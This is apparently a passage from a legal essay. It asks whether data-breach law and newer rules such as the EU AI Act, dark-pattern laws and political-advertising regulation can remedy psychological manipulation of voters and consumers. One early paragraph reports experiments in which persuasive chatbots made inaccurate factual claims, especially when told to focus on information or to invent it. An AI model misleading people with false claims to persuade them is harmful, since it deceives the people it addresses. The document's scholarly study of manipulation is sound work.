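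Luguri and Strahilevitz measured participants' personalities only to see who was susceptible. Everyone in a group saw the same screens, so the effects came from the interface and did not depend on profiling. These effects are much larger than the gains from personal data in the chatbot experiments, although accepting a cheap subscription is a different outcome from changing a political opinion. A campaign could use the same tricks on a donation page, but probably not on a ballot paper. It would not need to take anyone's data to do so, which makes a remedy based on data breaches a poor fit for some of the most effective techniques.

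### Whether a changed opinion shows manipulation

The opinion changes in these experiments don't by themselves show that anyone was manipulated, because accurate information changes minds too. The large effects in the 2025 Hackenburg study came mostly from conversations full of factual claims, which people could at least think about. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin's experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the attempt was not hidden.

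Not all of the factual claims were true. The researchers in the 2025 study checked the claims and rated 81% accurate overall, but that accuracy rate fell from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o when they told it to concentrate on information. They estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. A voter persuaded by a false statistic has a much better complaint than one who learned something true. But the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

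Personality matching also raises the question of whether an ad manipulates people or only persuades them. The puzzle-game ad for introverts asked whether the reader had had a hard day and suggested a puzzle to wind down with. It appealed to a trait without obviously exploiting a weakness, and a tired introvert might be glad to have seen it. The dark-pattern experiment comes closer to showing manipulation. Its control group shows how people choose when the buttons are plain, and a preselected button gives people no reason to want the product.

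*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for not tracking how often models use manipulative techniques or whether those techniques accompany changes in belief. In a better test, researchers might give all participants the same accurate facts, but add a covert appeal to a known weakness for a randomly chosen half. They could then reveal the appeal and ask participants whether they still stood by their decision.

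## How data-breach law would deal with manipulation

Data-breach law mostly deals with the company that held the data, not with whoever took it. This is part of why it suits Kilovaty's purpose. A court can decide whether a company protected a file of personality scores without first deciding how the use of those scores affected anyone's thinking.

According to the abstract of Kilovaty's article, data-breach law is meant to protect people from the "externalities" of certain cyber risks. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. If a retailer saves money by neglecting its servers, its customers bear the cost of a break-in. They can rarely tell beforehand whether a retailer is careful. Making the retailer disclose the breach and pay for the damage shifts some of the cost back to it. But a retailer that is liable only for losses from fraud has good reason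 to guard card numbers and little reason to guard data useful only for influencing people.

The claim about purpose is open to challenge. Breach notices can push companies to improve their security, help people limit the damage, inform regulators, and serve people's interest in knowing what has happened to their data. If limiting the damage matters most, the law's focus on money looks more sensible than Kilovaty allows, because a customer who learns that a thief has her card number can cancel the card, but she can't change her personality if data about it is stolen. States have extended their statutes for similar reasons. *States continue to expand definition of personal information*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicts that more states will cover login credentials, partly because notice helps people mitigate the harm. Deterrence gives Kilovaty a better argument, since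 a company can improve its security even when its customers can't limit the damage.

### A stolen personality profile

A hypothetical quiz company in California holds its users' names, page likes and personality scores, but no financial data. An intruder gets in through a neglected server, copies the file and sells it to a political consultant, who sends frightening advertisements to voters whose scores mark them as anxious. One of these voters finds out and goes to a lawyer.

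The lawyer's first problem is the type of data. Breach statutes protect only "personal information", which states define very differently, as The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, notes. California's statute lists a name combined with data such as a Social Security number, a bank account number or medical information, and a username combined with its password. It does not list page likes. The lawyer could argue that a neuroticism score is medical information, because that category includes a person's mental condition, but a marketing score is far from a diagnosis. The claim under the statute would probably fail before anyone considered harm, so the narrow view of harm that Kilovaty criticises is not the only obstacle.

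The access was unauthorised. In many states, a breach also requires that the intruder acquire the data, though in New York access alone has been enough since 2019. This intruder copied the file, which meets either test.

The company owes the voter no notice, because its file contains nothing on the list. Adding personality profiles to the list would not change this everywhere. Florida, for example, exempts a company from notifying people if it reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause identity theft or other financial harm. In *Psychological Data Breach Harms*, Kilovaty criticises the lack of notice in such cases and calls for a broader definition of "personal information". A state like Florida would also have to change its exemption. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers any information about an identifiable person and requires companies to tell people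 about a breach that is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. If the quiz company's users lived in France, it would probably have to notify them.

To sue in federal court, the voter would have to show standing. *Risk and Anxiety* recounts that in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court found the fear of surveillance, and the cost of guarding against it, too speculative to establish standing. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to her case. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses to sue over the false flags. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury, because no business had seen the flags in their files. By this reasoning, the voter has a stronger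 claim to standing than most people in the stolen file, because somebody has used her profile.

She must still show that her injury has a "close relationship" to one that courts traditionally recognised. *Emotionally Unstable*, a student note in the Fordham Law Review, calls the method for making this comparison "cryptic at best". If she complains that an intruder read her file, she can point to intrusion upon seclusion, the old tort of prying into someone's private affairs, which the Court named as a possible comparison. Manipulation has no equally close counterpart. Fraud requires a false statement, and the advertisement may have been accurate. Undue influence lets people escape contracts or wills made under someone else's domination, but a court cannot undo a vote. She would probably do better to sue over the theft of her profile than over the advertisement.

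Even then, ordinary negligence law might give her little, since she has no expenses to recover. California lets consumers whose data is breached because of poor security claim a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750 each, without proving a loss. But this right covers only a similar list of data types, so she can't use it. Adding profiles to that list would help her more than a new theory of manipulation, particularly in state courts, which don't have to apply the federal standing test.

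### When the platform allows the collection

The Cambridge Analytica data raises the same problem, and the question of access is much harder because Facebook had let Kogan's app collect the data. *Australia's Privacy Act*, from the digital-rights group Access Now, concludes that the episode was neither a breach nor a hack, because Facebook's terms of service were the only safeguard against abuse. *Cambridge Analytica*, a piece from the British defence think tank RUSI, also judged at the time that the evidence did not point to an illegal breach.

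The federal hacking law is little help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in exchange for money had not broken that law, because he was entitled to use the database and his reasons for using it did not matter. Kogan could make much the same argument about the data that Facebook let his app collect.

Kilovaty's best answer is probably that Facebook's permission should not be enough on its own. The friends had not agreed to anything, and Facebook's rules forbade Kogan to pass the data on. A legislature could define a breach to include any transfer that violates the terms on which someone obtained the data. That would cover Kogan's transfer, but it might also cover much ordinary sharing, such as when a woman lets a calendar app read her friends' birthdays without asking them. Bambauer (2019), who is sceptical of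 new privacy duties after Cambridge Analytica, warns of far-reaching implications that conflict with what consumers now expect.

Facebook's users got further with general privacy law than they could have with a breach statute. In 2019 a federal judge in California let them sue the company, ruling that the spread of their private information was itself a concrete injury, and in 2022 Facebook's parent company agreed to pay $725 million to settle. The ruling came before *TransUnion*, but the Supreme Court there listed disclosure of private information among the traditional harms, so the reasoning may well survive. The FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in July 2019 (Sun, *Cambridge Analytica*, 2020). The FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, which is probably the most useful relief against future manipulation.

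None of these proceedings required proof that an advertisement had changed a vote. They therefore leave manipulation unrecognised as an injury, as Kilovaty complains, but they also make recognising it seem less necessary in practice.

### Proving an effect on one voter

To recover damages for the manipulation itself, the voter in the quiz example would have to show that a neglected server affected her vote through an intruder, a consultant and an advertisement. The last link, from the advertisement to her vote, would be especially hard to show because the effects in most experiments on targeting are small.

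If 30,000 anxious voters saw the advertisement and strong evidence showed that it changed one vote in every hundred, it would have changed about 300 votes. But each voter would have only a 1% chance of being one of those 300, and a civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that her claim is more likely true than not. All 30,000 would therefore lose, including the 300 whose votes the advertisement changed.

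The law could avoid this problem by penalising the attempt to manipulate, as Spencer's definition would allow. A regulator could then rely on the figure for the whole audience without identifying the 300. Martin would go further and regulate firms that are in a position to manipulate people, without having to find individual instances.

The law could also compensate people for something that happened before the advertisement. *Data Breaches, Self-Realization, and Non-Economic Damages* (2025) argues that losing control of private information should be compensable in itself. In his 2021 article, Kilovaty focuses on the distress that breaches cause, citing research from psychology, psychiatry and internet studies on victims who develop serious emotional and mental conditions. He objects that breached companies have no duty to help these victims, and makes recommendations to regulators and companies.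 This usefully extends his 2019 argument, because someone in distress has been harmed even if nobody ever uses her data.

Courts have not settled whether distress about a future risk is a concrete injury. According to *Emotionally Unstable*, the Supreme Court left the question open in *TransUnion*, and lower courts have since disagreed. The note suggests comparing such distress to older claims for emotional harm caused by negligence. Some judges still look for financial harm. In April 2023, one dismissed a class action against Illuminate Education, a school software company, because the people affected could show no harm or identity theft. In a post reproduced in *Our Definition of Harm Is Harmful* (Dissent, 2023), the writer Bill Fitzgerald calls the dismissal consistent with earlier cases and a serious underestimate of how breaches hurt people.

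Distress is a poor proxy for manipulation, though. A voter swayed by hidden influence usually feels nothing wrong until someone tells her, while the most distressed victim of a breach may be someone the advertisements had no effect on. A remedy for distress would help many breach victims without singling out those who were manipulated.

### Data that a company holds lawfully

Facebook could have scored its own users and sold campaigns access to the anxious ones without any data breach. In *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, Cheong argues that a law concerned with access to data misses most of the problem, because people usually agree to share their data in exchange for a service.

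Kilovaty can reply that he offered breach law only as a "backdrop" until legislators write new rules. That seems a fair defence, since a law against one harm is worth having even if it doesn't prevent another. But a rule that penalises only the loss of data could also strengthen the largest platforms, because it would keep stolen profiles from rivals who also seek to influence people, while leaving the platforms free to use their own profiles.

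Other scholars have proposed ways to fill the gap. *Beyond Data Ownership* recommends letting people sue for privacy harms even when nobody has violated a statute, and setting stricter limits on how companies reuse data they collected for another purpose. Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, whose work Cheong discusses, propose a duty of loyalty, under which a company could not use data or design to influence trusting people against their best interests. Such a duty would suit shopping websites better than elections, where a person's interests are much harder to judge.

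### Whether a remedy would restrict speech

Breach law has an advantage here because the quiz company never sent the voter a political message, so a rule that makes it secure its servers does not restrict what anyone may tell her. But if she sues the campaign and her damages depend on how well its advertisement persuaded her, the campaign would be paying because its political speech was persuasive. That is hard to reconcile with *Sorrell*.

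The law professor Helen Norton provides a partial answer. As Cheong explains, Norton, like Susser and colleagues, treats manipulation as covert influence. She argues that its distinct harms give the government a strong enough interest to justify carefully tailored rules, and that manipulative interfaces may be better understood as conduct than as speech. Her argument works well for a preselected button but much less well for a candidate's advertisement about burglary, which is political speech in any ordinary sense.

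### Rules aimed at manipulation itself

Several newer laws apply even without a data breach. Lechevalier (2024) compares the rules on dark patterns and finds that European legislators have built a relatively precise framework, while American lawmakers have been more restrained.

California is the main American exception. Its privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Since 2023, agreement obtained through a dark pattern has not counted as consent. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, draws on the work of Susser and colleagues to suggest a similar rule, that companies should be able to rely on consent only if they used no dark patterns. The false promise in Kogan's quiz might well count as a dark pattern under California's definition, but an advertisement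 that merely frightens a voter would not, because it is not an interface for making a choice.

No federal statute clearly bans dark patterns as such, so the FTC relies on other powers. Manikandan describes its settlement with Amazon over Prime, which customers could cancel only by going through four pages, six clicks and 15 options. Amazon had objected that the FTC was enforcing a prohibition that did not exist, but it now has to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

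Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It excludes practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers, so it doesn't apply to many familiar forms of manipulation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled users about whether X had verified an account.

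These laws haven't settled how to define manipulation. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) finds considerable disagreement about its elements, and proposes that EU consumer law define it by listing specific violations of autonomy. In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025), Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues argue that existing definitions lack workable thresholds and focus too much on individual choices, and so miss small harms that add up across millions of people. They would instead ask whether a company used its control over the design to benefit itself at a vulnerable person's expense.

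Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

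Many critics consider the ban too narrow. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, examined an earlier draft that covered only subliminal techniques and the vulnerabilities of certain groups. A subliminal message is hard to prove, because once someone notices it, it is arguably no longer subliminal. Cohen also thought that a list of vulnerable groups missed the main danger, which is that a system can learn a particular person's weaknesses. The final text partly addresses these criticisms by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, and by covering systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, still finds it under-inclusive and would define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that language models can mislead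 people with accurate statements and without anyone planning it. It overstates the final text's limits by describing the ban as covering only intentional, subliminal manipulation, but its complaint about harm is harder to answer. The Commission's guidelines, which it quotes, define significant harm as harm to health or to financial and economic interests.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) likewise stresses that much manipulation remains legal unless someone proves a harm beyond a social wrong. A voter who chose a different sheriff because an AI system played on her anxiety has not obviously lost health or money, so the AI Act has much the same limit in her case that Kilovaty criticised in American breach law.

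His article is not a standard reference in this debate. Cohen's list of legal scholars who have tried to identify the central features of manipulation includes Susser and colleagues, Zarsky, Calo and Spencer, but not Kilovaty. Citron and Solove do cite him, as does Martin, for his passages on what manipulation is and when it is wrong.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, most closely matches Kilovaty's concern for voters. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political advertisement online must have collected the data from the person herself, with her explicit consent to that use. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or health. The stolen quiz scores would fail these conditions, as would Kogan's data on his users' friends, and nobody would have to show that an advertisement worked.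 The rules also apply to platforms that hold their data lawfully. Spencer had similarly recommended protecting consumers through comprehensive data-protection law rather than a direct ban on manipulation. But the regulation has also hindered political speech, because Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, even those of campaigns that had never profiled anyone.
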